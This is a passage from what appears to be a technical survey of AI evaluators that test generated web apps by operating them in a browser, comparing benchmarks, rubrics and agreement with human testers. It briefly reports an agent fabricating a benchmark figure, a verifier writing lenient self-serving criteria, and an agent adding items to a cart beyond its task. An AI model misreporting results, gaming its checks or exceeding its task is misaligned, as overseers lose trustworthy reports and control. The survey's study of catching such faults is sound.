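An evaluator that ignores the generator's account of its work has to inspect the work itself by reading the code, viewing screenshots or operating the program. Operating the program costs the most and can introduce new errors, such as missing a visible button. Experiments with 2025 models gave mixed results on whether operating the program produces better verdicts than reading the code. Experiments with 2026 models mostly showed that it does, usually by a few percentage points.

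### What the evaluator observes

A browser can supply several views of the same page, and each leaves something out:

| View | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Layout, colors, one element covering another | Anything below the visible area or inside a closed menu |
| Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's tree of all the elements on a page | Exact text and settings, including those of hidden elements | How the page looks to a person |
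| Accessibility tree, a shorter tree made for screen readers | The name and role of each button and box | Colors, spacing and unlabeled pictures |
| Console and network logs | Program errors and failed requests | Faults that cause no error |
| Video and sound recording | Movement, flicker and audio | Data that the server stores |

None of these views reveals a double-booking fault until the evaluator tries to double-book. Even then, the console may stay empty, because overlapping bookings cause an error only if a programmer has written a rule against them.

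Many evaluators combine different views of a program. The one in *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reads the accessibility tree alongside screenshots. The evaluator in *FronTalk* (2026) can crop part of a screenshot and compare two images of that part, which helps it detect small changes such as a button that darkens under the pointer. Games are especially hard to describe in text. Many draw everything on a single canvas, so the DOM may contain only one element when a player sees dozens of objects.

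### Actions, time and records

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives its evaluator a typical set of actions: click, double-click, drag, move the pointer, type, hold a key, wait and finish. After each action, the harness returns a new screenshot, the pointer's position, the keys held down and whether the command ran. In the main experiments, the evaluator could take up to 30 actions per application. The limit saves money, but an evaluator that runs out of actions before it finds a booking form may report that the form is missing.

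Games are also difficult to test because a model can take several seconds to choose an action, and a game character may fall off a ledge in that time. Chi and colleagues' harness therefore controls the game's clocks, freezing the game while the model chooses an action and usually advancing it by half a second per action. Other applications run in real time, with a pause after each action so the page can finish updating.

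The evaluator needs records from before and after an action to show that the action changed something. In the double-booking test, it should record the calendar, make the overlapping request, save the response, reload the page and record the calendar again. Without the first record, it would be unclear whether the 10:30 booking was there before the request.

Records of a run can still contain too little evidence to support a verdict. In *EvoWeb* (2026), people checked 300 runs of the browser evaluator. They could judge 261 from screenshots and agreed with the evaluator on 95.0% of those. They had to inspect the live application for the other 39, and agreement fell to 38.5%. Some drop is expected because these cases were ambiguous, but one this large is a good reason not to treat missing evidence as a pass.

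Each test also needs a clean starting point. Chi and colleagues open each application in a separate browser context, an isolated session with its own cookies and stored data. This clears what the browser has saved, but not the bookings in the server's database, which all users share, so the harness must restore a saved copy of the database before each test. If several tests run at once, each needs its own copy of the database or its own room.

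### Choosing actions one at a time or in advance

An evaluator can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, which takes a model call for every action. It can also write out the whole sequence at the start with a single call, but the plan may fail if the page does something unexpected. Suppose the plan is to choose Room A, type the time and click "Reserve", but the page shows a box for the user's name after the first click. The evaluator will type "10:30" into that box, and the rest of the test will be useless.

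Chi and colleagues compared both methods with a third, which clicks and types at random among the visible controls and needs no model to choose actions. They trained judges on recordings from each method and measured how often the judges preferred the same page as human users. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement was 68.0% with random actions, 69.0% with actions planned in advance and 70.1% with actions chosen one at a time. The differences were larger for games. One judge reached 75.0% with recordings of actions chosen one at a time and 70.0% with random ones. These figures come from one trained judge per method, so small differences may be due to chance.

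Planning in advance is therefore an efficient way to predict which of two pages people will like. A judge can form an impression of a page from whatever states the recording shows. Planning in advance is riskier for checking acceptance criteria, because a test for double booking, for example, is useless unless the evaluator submits the second request.

The tester's skill also matters. When Chi and colleagues replaced the recordings in a separate set of game comparisons with ones from a weaker browser agent, agreement fell by about 3 points, to slightly below that of judges that had seen only the code. The judges given the weaker recordings had been trained on the better ones, which may have exaggerated the drop, but recordings from a weak tester can evidently be worse than no recordings.

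### The four stages of WebCompass

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete evaluator of this kind. The benchmark has 1,526 web-coding tasks. In 326 of them, a model must build a site from a description, screenshots or a video. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluates these sites in a Chrome browser that it controls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

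In the first stage, a model turns the request into 10 to 16 checks worth 100 points in total. One check, worth 10 points, tests whether the page loads without errors. The checks of the requested functions are together worth 60 to 70 points, and those of the design 20 to 25. Each check lists the actions to take, the expected result and the deductions. In one 12-point check for a chess site, the evaluator clicks a white pawn and then a legal square. The evaluator deducts 4 points if the site does not highlight the pawn, 4 if it does not mark the legal moves, and 2 if the pawn moves without an animation. The evaluator cannot add or change criteria after this stage.

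In the second stage, the evaluator opens the site and carries out the actions, saving the DOM, console messages and screenshots. In the third, it writes short JavaScript tests to confirm what it saw. A test can fail only because it uses the name "reserve" for a button that the generator named "book-now". The evaluator is allowed to correct the name in the test, but not to change the behavior that the test requires. In the fourth stage, it scores each check, and a score is invalid unless a screenshot, test result or console message supports it.

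The benchmark combines the checks in each category using a harmonic mean, which punishes uneven work:

score = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

Here n is the number of checks and each r is the share of points earned on a check. A score of zero on a check counts as one point, which avoids division by zero. If a site gets full marks on two 10-point checks and nothing on a third, its score is 3 / (1 + 1 + 10), or 25%, compared with 67% for an ordinary average.

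Under the rules, a site that never starts gets zero for function and design. If a site crashes during testing, the evaluator scores its design from the first view and gives zero for the functions it could not reach.

These rules do a lot to stop the evaluator from lowering its standards to suit the site, but they leave some gaps. A corrected name might point the test at the wrong button. A script can also "click" a button that another element covers, which no user could do. When a test fails, the evaluator reads the code to find out why, so it sees the generator's comments. And because the checklist is fixed, a serious fault that the evaluator finds outside it may not lower the site's score.

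The method is expensive. An evaluation cost $4.66 on average with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead reduced the cost to $1.02, but its scores followed human scores less closely.

### WebDevJudge

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an evaluator that uses a browser judges web pages better than a model that never opens them. The researchers began with 10,501 requests from WebDev Arena, where users compare pages built by two models. After removing duplicates, unclear requests and pages that would not run, they sampled 700 pairs and kept 654. Two of the researchers tried the pages in each pair and chose the better one or called a tie.

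The two annotators needed a rubric to judge the pairs consistently. Their agreement was 65% on a sample of 100 pairs without a rubric and at least 90% on 50 pairs with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics for the full set from the users' requests, and each rubric had about 30 yes-or-no checks.

The static judges received the code and, if they could process images, a screenshot of the opening page. They either compared the two pages directly or graded each one separately, and the researchers then compared the grades. The browser-using pipeline graded each page separately. Its agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, tried to complete the rubric's checks, with at most 5 actions for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one.

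| Judge | Graded singly, rating scales | Graded singly, rubric | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | – | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (code only) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.1% |
| Browser-using pipeline | – | 60.6% | – |
| People | – | – | 84.6% |

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the expert preferences. The gap between 60.6% for the browser-using pipeline and 70.3% for the best static judge is misleading because the static judge saw both pages at once, and comparing pages in pairs raised agreement by more than 8 points on average. The fairest comparison is with static judges that graded each page separately using the same rubrics. They reached 65.0% and 66.3%, so the pipeline that operated the pages still agreed with the experts less often than the judges that read the code.

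Li and colleagues blame errors that build up from one stage to the next. Some checks were so vague that any page would pass, and others were so specific that a small design difference caused a failure. The agent then got lost on pages or misread them. It did better on interactive checks (55.7%) than on checks of fixed elements (51.1%), which fits the idea that a browser is most useful for checking behavior.

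In paired comparisons, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts less often when it saw only screenshots (60.6%) than when it saw only code (69.6%). Seeing both raised agreement only to 70.3%. When it graded pages one at a time, adding a screenshot to the code slightly lowered agreement, from 62.7% to 60.9%.

Ties account for much of the remaining gap between models and people. On the 545 pairs that had a winner, GPT-4.1's paired verdicts matched the experts' 83.5% of the time. With rating scales, GPT-4.1 gave consistent verdicts in only 85% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the pages. Judging every pair in both orders and calling any disagreement a tie lowered agreement from 70.3% to 68.3%.

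### Rubrics and rating scales

The rating scales ran from 1 to 5 and covered 13 qualities, such as error handling and visual consistency. For judges that graded pages one at a time, switching from these scales to rubrics of yes-or-no checks raised agreement on the pairs with a winner from 69.7% to 74.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.9% to 74.9% for GPT-4o. With a yes-or-no check, the judge doesn't need to know what a 3 for error handling looks like or apply that standard consistently from page to page.

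In paired comparisons, the criteria made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts 70.0% of the time when it simply named the better page and 70.2% of the time when it used rating scales. But an evaluator in a harness usually has only one page to judge, so the single-page results are the relevant ones.

The advantage of rubrics may be smaller than it looks, because the experts used the same rubrics when they chose their preferences. A judge given those rubrics was therefore applying the same criteria as the experts. Rubrics can also lead judges to read requirements literally. One rubric required a row where users could rate a "Demonstration", but the row on the page was labelled "Presentation". A person accepted the row, while a static judge and the browser agent both rejected it, even though they had been instructed to accept equivalent features.

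### The 502 single-feature tests

Preferences reflect taste as well as behavior, so Li and colleagues also built a set of 502 tests that each check whether one feature works, such as whether clicking the "Market" tab shows a list of cryptocurrencies. Human testers could complete 279 of the tests but not the other 223. The most common reasons for failure were controls that did nothing (36%) and missing elements (31%). In about 8% of the failures, the test itself was faulty, such as one that expected scrolling through a chat to log the user out.

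The browser agent had a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 70.3%, while GPT-4.1, reading only the code, had a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 90.0%. "Positive" here means a working feature, so the figures translate into these errors:

| | Browser agent | GPT-4.1 reading code |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, out of 223 broken features | 42 (19%) | 97 (43%) |
| False fails, out of 279 working features | 83 (30%) | 28 (10%) |
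| Overall accuracy | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The two judges were equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 tended to find code that looked relevant and assume it worked. The agent often failed to complete a task and attributed the failure to the page. In one case it rejected a feature because it missed the "regenerate" button in its own screenshot.

Which judge is more useful depends on how much of the work is broken. In the earlier example of a build that fails 6 of its 27 criteria, the browser agent, at its error rates, would catch 4.9 defects on average and raise 6.2 false alarms. GPT-4.1 would catch 3.4 and raise 2.1. The agent would catch more defects, but most of its reports would lead the generator to repair something that already works.

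Li and colleagues combined the two judges, which make opposite mistakes, but agreement on the 654 pairs rose only from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3. They kept the static judge's verdicts on each page's purpose and appearance, and for interactive checks they accepted a feature if either judge accepted it.

The rule itself explains why the gain was so small. Adding the agent's verdict can turn a rejection by the code reader into an acceptance, but never the reverse. It can therefore correct GPT-4.1's false fails, which were already rare, but not its false passes, which were its main weakness. Requiring both judges to accept would have the opposite problem. If their errors on the 502 tests were independent, the two rules would give:

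| Rule | False passes | False fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if either judge accepts | 121 | 8 | 74% |
| Accept only if both accept | 18 | 103 | 76% |

Neither rule does much better than one judge alone. A disagreement between judges is more useful as a signal to test again. If the code seems to contain a working feature that the agent could not find, a second attempt can start from where the feature appears in the code.

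### An earlier result in favor of using the program

Two months before *WebDevJudge*, Bian and colleagues had reported a much better result. Their evaluator, AppEvalPilot, part of the RealDevWorld testing framework, writes 15 to 20 test cases from the requirements, carries them out and marks each as passed, failed or uncertain. They tried it on 49 applications made by the commercial app builder Lovable. Its verdicts on test cases matched those of human testers 92% of the time, and its scores for whole applications correlated with theirs at 0.85. Testing an application took 9 minutes and cost $0.26.

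In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the applications' code for quality and their screenshots for appearance. On average, the code scores were 2.79 times as far from the human scores as AppEvalPilot's were, and the screenshot scores were 3.34 times as far. But the human scores measured how many requested features worked, which neither static score was meant to measure. *WebDevJudge* made a fairer comparison by asking its static judges the same question as the agent.

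The 92% figure also doesn't account for badly chosen tests, because the human testers carried out test cases that AppEvalPilot had written. AppEvalPilot still did much better than other browser agents on the same applications. Browser-Use, for example, reached 76% accuracy and a correlation of 0.58. Other testers improved by an average of 0.17 when they received AppEvalPilot's test cases, so much of its advantage came from planning the tests well.

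Accuracy also depends on which agent uses the program. *Creating Meaningful Evaluations for Agentic App Builders*, by the company Create, reports that Anthropic's browser agent was about 90% accurate on the company's own tests and OpenAI's was about 70% accurate. A weak result for one agent in 2025 was therefore not good evidence against the whole approach.

### Comparisons with 2026 models

All the models in those two studies are now old, and browser agents have improved a great deal since. The largest comparison so far, by Chi and colleagues in October 2026, uses 6,858 pairs of applications that users of the Arena website compared in July, excluding ties. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, agreement with the users was 65.6% from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with a recording of an agent using the application. With GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, agreement did not differ significantly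 between the three.

A separate experiment with trained judges, on games only and without code, helps explain what interaction adds. Agreement was 64.4% with only the first image of a recording, 67.8% with the first four and 69.3% with all 26. A sharper single screenshot made almost no difference, so the judges needed to see the game in motion. In another test, adding the agent's written actions and reasoning to the video made no difference, so a harness may lose little by giving the judge the recording without them.

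Using the program helped more when the question was whether a specific feature worked. From real conversations in which users built games with an AI agent, Chi and colleagues collected 323 requirements that were broken and 89 that were working. GPT-5.6 Sol either read the code alone or also played the game:

| | Code only | Code and playing |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements identified | 63.0% | 71.1% |
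| Working requirements identified | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two | 77.0% | 81.6% |

Playing the game exposed about 26 more of the 323 faults and did not increase false fails. In *WebDevJudge*, the browser agent made far more false fails than the code reader. Models have improved since then, but the setup also changed. The *WebDevJudge* agent worked without the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol could both read the code and play the game. The 323 faults came from complaints by people playing the games, which probably favors an evaluator that plays them too.

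The same study has the most direct evidence that better checking leads to better programs. GPT-5.6 Luna tried to repair the broken games and checked its own repairs, for up to five rounds. It fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements when it could play the game and 55.4% when it could only read the code. GPT-5.6 Sol decided which repairs had worked, and the advantage remained when Sol judged them from the code alone. No person confirmed the final results. Because Luna checked its own work, the experiment is stronger evidence for using the program than for having a separate evaluator.

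*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using human ratings of 528 web pages. Agreement with the human raters on which page was better overall was 53.8% from code, 56.7% with a screenshot and 61.6% with the full evaluator, which explores the page and records video and sound. On functionality alone, the figures were 29.5%, 32.1% and 52.9%. Overall preferences therefore understate how much a browser helps in judging whether a page works. In one example, a Super Mario game had code for every requested feature, but when the evaluator played it, the character could not jump far enough to clear the first gap.

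The timing of the judgment affected agreement even more than the interaction did. When the evaluator scored the page after each action instead of waiting until it had all the evidence, overall agreement fell to 40.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to early scores biasing how the evaluator interprets later evidence.

The Qwen Team also reports in *The Verification Horizon* that an interactive judge worked better than static ones as a source of training rewards.

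### What a browser cannot reveal

Some faults don't appear on the screen. For example, a play button can change to a pause button even though no sound plays. A harness can record the sound, as Yang and colleagues' does, but only a model that accepts audio can judge the recording.

Security holes are more serious. The booking page might work perfectly while storing passwords as plain text or letting any user cancel anyone's booking by changing a number in a request to the server. An evaluator that only clicks buttons on the page will never send such a request. Reading the code can expose both faults, and a test that sends altered requests can expose the second. *WebCompass* and *Cookie-Bench* cover only the part of an application that runs in the browser, so a high score on either is no evidence that the server is secure.

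The harness can also hide faults. Freezing a game between actions gives the evaluator time to think but makes it harder to notice that the game is too fast for a person to play. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator cannot reliably judge games and animations that depend on precise timing.

Rare timing faults are the hardest to catch by clicking. Suppose a booking page accepts a double booking only when two people press "Reserve" at almost the same moment, and then only once in 200 attempts. An evaluator that opened two browser sessions and tried ten times would have about a 5% chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance. A short program can make that many attempts in minutes by sending pairs of simultaneous requests. A code reviewer may notice straight away that the server checks for overlaps and saves the booking in two separate steps.

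## Studies of how acceptance criteria are written

An evaluator usually runs a particular test, such as trying to make a double booking, because a written criterion requires it, so anything the criteria omit is likely to go untested. Models often write these criteria, and researchers have begun to catalog the models' mistakes.

### A starting state, an action and an expected result

The meeting-room example at the start had the usual form of a testable criterion: a starting state, an action and an expected result. "Users can book rooms" only hints at the action. A developer could turn it into four criteria:

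| Criterion | Starting state | Action | Expected result after a reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary booking | Room A is free all Tuesday | A user reserves it from 10:00 to 11:00 | The calendar shows the booking |
| No double booking | Room A has a booking from 10:00 to 11:00 | Another user requests it from 9:30 to 10:30 | The calendar shows only the first booking |
| Back-to-back bookings | Room A has a booking from 10:00 to 11:00 | Another user requests it from 11:00 to 12:00 | The calendar shows both bookings |
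| Separate rooms | Room A has a booking from 10:00 to 11:00 | Another user requests Room B from 10:00 to 11:00 | The calendar shows one booking in each room |

The user left one rule unstated, the rule against double booking. The criteria for back-to-back bookings and separate rooms detect a page that applies this rule too broadly.

Programmers wrote acceptance criteria in the given-when-then form long before AI evaluators existed. North, in *What's in a Story?*, gives a template from behavior-driven development, in which teams describe what software should do through concrete examples. Each example states a context ("given"), an event ("when") and the outcome that follows ("then"). Fowler (2013), in *Given When Then*, credits the format to North and Chris Matts. *The Truth about BDD* notes that every such example describes a transition from one program state to another.

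*Creating better acceptance criteria for user stories* (2015), by developers in the British government, advises leaving technical details and the choice of solution out of the criteria. This advice suits AI evaluators because two generators will build the same feature differently. A criterion that requires a button labeled "Reserve" would fail a good page that uses "Book" instead.

*WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of 442 web-page tasks, bases its tests on state transitions. Each test has a starting state, a goal in ordinary language, preconditions, and results to check in the DOM and in screenshots. The evaluator restores the starting state by replaying actions that worked earlier. In one shopping-cart test, the evaluator unchecks the only selected item, after which the total should fall to zero and the checkout button should stop working. A faulty page changed the checkbox but left the old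 total and an active checkout button, and it would have passed a criterion that checked only whether the box responds.

*WebRISE* planted 25 such state defects in working pages to measure how much its format helps. Tests in that format caught 16. Criteria that only paired an action with an expected result caught 8 if any verdict other than a clear "yes" counted as detection, and 1 if only a "no" counted. The comparison favors the new format because every planted defect was a kind it was designed to catch. The benchmark also leaves out servers and multiple users, so it could not test double booking by two people.

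### Common faults in model-written rubrics

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Browserbase, give the most detailed account of how model-written criteria go wrong. Their Universal Verifier (April 2026), mentioned earlier, judges recorded trajectories of agents on existing websites. It doesn't click on anything, so it can't perform a test the agent left out. Its rules for writing criteria should still be useful for an evaluator that operates a page, but its accuracy figures may not apply to one.

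The models often invented requirements. In one task, an agent had to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also included criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent failed with 5 of 9 points, but would have passed with 5 of 6 without the invented criteria. The researchers now instruct the model to include only criteria that the task requires.

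That instruction requires some judgment. The user didn't ask for a rule against double booking either, but the page needs one to do what the user wanted, whereas it could do so without, say, a filter for room size. In *WebRISE*, 2,995 of the 5,271 requirements are unstated, so forbidding all unstated requirements would remove more than half of the checks. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a system that settles doubtful cases by letting the user review the acceptance tests before the generator builds anything.

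Some rubrics penalized a single error several times. An agent that identified the wrong neighborhood and then searched correctly for hotels there could lose points for both steps. Rosset and colleagues now judge each step by whether it was reasonable given what the agent believed at that point. In one task, the agent had to find the person with the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

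In web applications too, one fault can make several tests fail, as in the earlier example of the failed login, and the generator may receive ten reports about the same fault. *WebRISE* marks a test as skipped if the evaluator cannot reach the test's starting state. A skipped test earns no credit, but the developer can see from the label that the fault lies elsewhere.

Early versions of the Universal Verifier wrote and scored the rubric in a single step. The model tended to write criteria that were lenient enough for the agent to satisfy, or that described what the agent had done instead of what the user had asked for. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by writing the rubric from the task alone, as Sun and colleagues do in the system described earlier. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) similarly has a separate agent write the criteria for browser games from the specification before any game exists.

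Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. One user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or a statement that no such flight was available. A rubric that always required a price would penalize an agent for correctly reporting that there was no flight. The verifier therefore marks the price criterion as conditional and examines the screenshots before deciding whether it applies.

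Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in kappa while they were developing the verifier. They base this on the order in which they made changes, not on a controlled comparison. Which model writes the rubric seems to matter less. When six models scored runs, their average kappa for whether the task had succeeded was 0.66 with their own rubrics and 0.67 with rubrics written by GPT-5.2. All the models had the improved instructions for writing rubrics.

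### Scores for the process and the outcome

The Universal Verifier gives each run two results. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the steps:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

The agent in the AirAsia task earned 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for checking whether flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. The price criterion counted because flights existed, so the agent scored 10/13, or 77%. If there had been no flights, the criterion would have been excluded from both the points earned and the points possible, and the agent would have scored 9/9. Keeping its 4 points in the denominator would have lowered that to 9/13. To convert the process score to a pass or fail, the researchers require at least 80% for a pass.

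The outcome is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A reasonable user would accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but not a warranty they hadn't asked for.

A harness that builds applications should decide whether to accept a page based on the outcome, since the user needs the page to work whatever the reason for a failure. A process score could help decide what to do next. In the earlier case of the missing mail service, changing the test environment makes more sense than asking the generator to rewrite its code.

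### Matching evidence to criteria

A long run can produce dozens of screenshots, and the one that shows whether a criterion was met may be anywhere among them. The evaluator from WebVoyager, an earlier web-agent project, gives a model all the screenshots, or only the last ones if there are too many. WebJudge, another earlier verifier, selects the ones that seem most relevant to the task as a whole. The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each one. For the double-booking criterion, it could pick out the refusal and the reloaded calendar even if forty unrelated screenshots followed. When two screenshots are equally relevant, it favors the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. This method is thorough but takes many model calls. One typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65.

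The verifier also scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's written actions and once with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores may mean that the agent made something up. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot. In one case, it caught an agent reporting that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, when the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

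This rule protects against false claims by the agent but not against false messages on the page, such as the "Booking saved" message described earlier. An evaluator that operates the page can reload the calendar to check the booking, whereas the Universal Verifier depends on the agent having done so.

### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifiers' outcome judgments with human labels on 140 runs. They also gave the older verifiers GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses:

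| Verifier | Model | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The published rates imply that about 81 of the runs succeeded and 59 failed. The Universal Verifier therefore accepted about one failed run and rejected about 26 successful ones. That trade-off is good if a false pass is very harmful, but a harness that rejected a third of its good builds would waste a lot of money on repairs.

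The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 described earlier was made in the WebVoyager verifier. WebJudge also became stricter with GPT-5.2, but its kappa fell. On another set of 106 runs, the newer model raised kappa for both verifiers, but neither exceeded 0.36. These modest gains suggest that most of the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

The researchers also used the 140 runs to develop the verifier, so those runs are a generous test. Outside annotators labeled the 106 runs, so that set is more independent. But the kappa of 0.58 reported earlier for this set used labels that the annotators gave *after* seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against the labels they gave before seeing them, kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people considered successful. Kappa between the annotators before they saw the verifier's output was 0.57. The claim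 that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore depends on using the later labels.

The revised labels may still be more accurate. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche, then reversed that judgment after the verifier flagged a cheaper one in the results. The verifier found real mistakes that people had missed, but some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

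### Averages, thresholds and trees

A rubric needs a rule for turning its verdicts into a decision. Averaging them is simple, but good results elsewhere can offset a fatal fault. The minimum grades in Anthropic's harness prevent this. Requiring every criterion to pass is stricter still, but then a minor fault fails the page just as a fatal one does.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses a tree of criteria to distinguish between them. The benchmark has 130 web-research tasks, and its judges check written answers and their citations, not applications. Each criterion at the bottom of a tree gets 0 or 1. Criteria higher up combine the scores below them, some of which the rubric marks as critical:

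- If any critical part scores less than 1, the whole scores 0.
- If all critical parts score 1, the whole gets the average of its non-critical parts.
- If all the parts are critical and score 1, the whole scores 1.

When a task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, the budget is critical. An answer that exceeds it scores 0, while one within it gets partial credit for each suitable piece.

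Suppose a developer marks ordinary booking and the rule against double booking as critical, and the other two booking criteria as non-critical. Two pages that each fail one criterion then get very different scores:

| Rule | Page that allows double bookings | Page that refuses back-to-back bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 75% | 75% |
| Every criterion must pass | Reject | Reject |
| Tree | 0% | 50% |

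The second page scores 50% because meeting the critical criteria makes partial credit possible but does not add to it. The tree gives the generator useful information about which fault matters more. A harness would still need a rule for deciding whether 50% is good enough.

Marking every criterion as critical would remove this benefit and bring back the earlier problem, in which an evaluator that wrongly failed each of 27 criteria 5% of the time rejected 75% of perfect builds. With only two critical criteria, the same evaluator would give a perfect page a score of 0 about 10% of the time.

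Trees can also account for the order of steps. If a task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, *Mind2Web 2* gives no credit for the email when the paper is wrong. The Universal Verifier's process score would give credit for correctly finding the wrong author's email. Both rules are reasonable, since a user has no use for the wrong email but a developer may want to know that the agent made only one mistake.

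A careful human check of 720 individual verdicts in *Mind2Web 2* found only 7 errors by the automated judges. Of the 35 initial disagreements, 27 turned out to be the human evaluator's mistakes. But the average tree of criteria has 34 at the bottom level, so if errors were independent, about 28% of trees of that size would contain at least one wrong verdict.

Averages can also make incomplete work look better than it is. OpenAI's Deep Research, the best system in the study, scored 54% on average but fully completed only 28% of the tasks.

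### Fixed criteria with checks for each page

*LiveEvalBench* applies the same criteria to every model that receives the same request, but the evaluator adapts its tests to the page each model built. For example, choosing a date might mean clicking on a calendar on one page and using a drop-down list on another.

Three evaluators share the work. A Build Engineer installs and starts the project, a Code Engineer reads its source code, and a UI Tester operates it in a browser without seeing the code. Each has its own set of permitted tools, and a developer can change the tools to add another kind of tester, such as a phone user who can touch the screen but has no keyboard.

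The evaluator inspects the page, then writes concrete checks, each with preconditions, expected signs and conditions for success. For example, the criterion "Interaction experience" might become a check that the "Reserve" button responds when the pointer moves over it. If one check fails, the criterion fails. Because the evaluator adapts its checks to the page, a page with more controls may get more checks and so more chances to fail wrongly. At a 5% false fail rate per check, a criterion with five independent checks would wrongly fail 23% of the time.

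Every verdict must come with evidence, but the evidence can be inadequate. In one run, the UI Tester moved the pointer over a button, detected no obvious change and failed the page, although it had not recorded how the button looked beforehand.

The researchers compared the UI Tester's verdicts on 70 projects with those of three people. The tester's majority verdict from three runs matched the human majority 85.7% of the time. Dividing the work among three evaluators also made the scores more informative. A single evaluator doing all three jobs in one pass gave 21 of the 70 projects zero and the other 49 full marks. The three separate evaluators gave only three projects full marks and scored most of the others between zero and full marks.

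The scoring awards 15 points for the build, 30 for the code and 45 for appearance and interaction. The criteria taken from the user's request appear in the report but carry no points of their own. A harness that copied this scoring and accepted pages by total score could therefore accept an attractive page that allows double bookings.

### When the evaluator may add criteria

A fixed list of criteria keeps the evaluator from adjusting its standards to suit the work and makes builds comparable. *Vibe Code Bench* uses workflows that its authors wrote in advance, and sprint contracts settle the tests before coding begins. But a fixed list can miss serious faults that nobody anticipated.

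Leaving the criteria to the evaluator also causes problems. *AppBench*, a Stanford student project from early 2025 by McLaughlin, Mo and colleagues, asked a computer-using agent simply to "evaluate" applications and got inconsistent results. Tests that a model wrote on the spot also varied a lot, while predefined unit tests were brittle. The project gives no figures for these attempts, and current agents would probably do better.

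*WebGameBench* (2026) gives the evaluator a fixed specification but lets it derive its own checks. The evaluator then marks each requirement as passed, failed or unverified. The "unverified" label means it doesn't have to guess when it could not complete a test. Kong and colleagues also make agents write a checklist before testing, so their benchmark measures whether an agent can think of the right checks as well as carry them out.

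A harness can also combine free exploration with a fixed list of criteria. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has an agent explore each application without seeing the criteria. A separate judge then applies the criteria to the recorded evidence and must cite that evidence for every verdict. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model looks at the code that has not yet run and suggests what to try. On 360 applications, these suggestions raised the median share of functions exercised from 91.9% to 94.3%. The system's overall scores matched human preferences on 85.3% of 197 pairs of applications, although this does not measure how much hiding the criteria helped.

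This approach is poorly suited to finding missing rules. If the generator never wrote code to prevent double bookings, there is no unused code to prompt a test for them. The exploring agent may make one successful booking and move on, leaving the judge with no evidence about overlapping requests. An evaluator should therefore run the fixed tests as well as explore.

The Universal Verifier allows new criteria after a run only for unwanted actions. It looks for these actions and adds a criterion for each, because no rubric can list them all in advance. For example, an agent that Rosset and colleagues tested had only to compare shipping options for a car part, but it also put the part in the shopping cart. Adding criteria this way is safer than writing the whole rubric after seeing the work, because the additions can only lower the score.

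A web-application evaluator could follow the same principle. It would have to test every criterion on the original list, but it could add a criterion for a fault it found if it stated the starting state, action and expected result and explained how the fault conflicts with the user's request. The added criterion would stay on the list for later rounds. To keep the evaluator from adding requirements indefinitely, the developer could let an added criterion block acceptance only when the fault defeats the application's purpose, and send the others to the user as suggestions.

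## Agreement with human testers and defects missed

Even with good acceptance criteria, an evaluator can miss a defect by reaching the wrong verdict on a written test or by not running the test that would have exposed the defect. Researchers measure the first problem by giving a model and a person the same test and comparing their verdicts. They measure the second by giving a model an application with known defects and counting how many it finds. Evaluators are much better at carrying out written tests than at finding defects on their own, and this is still true of models released in the second half of 2026.

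### Following a written test

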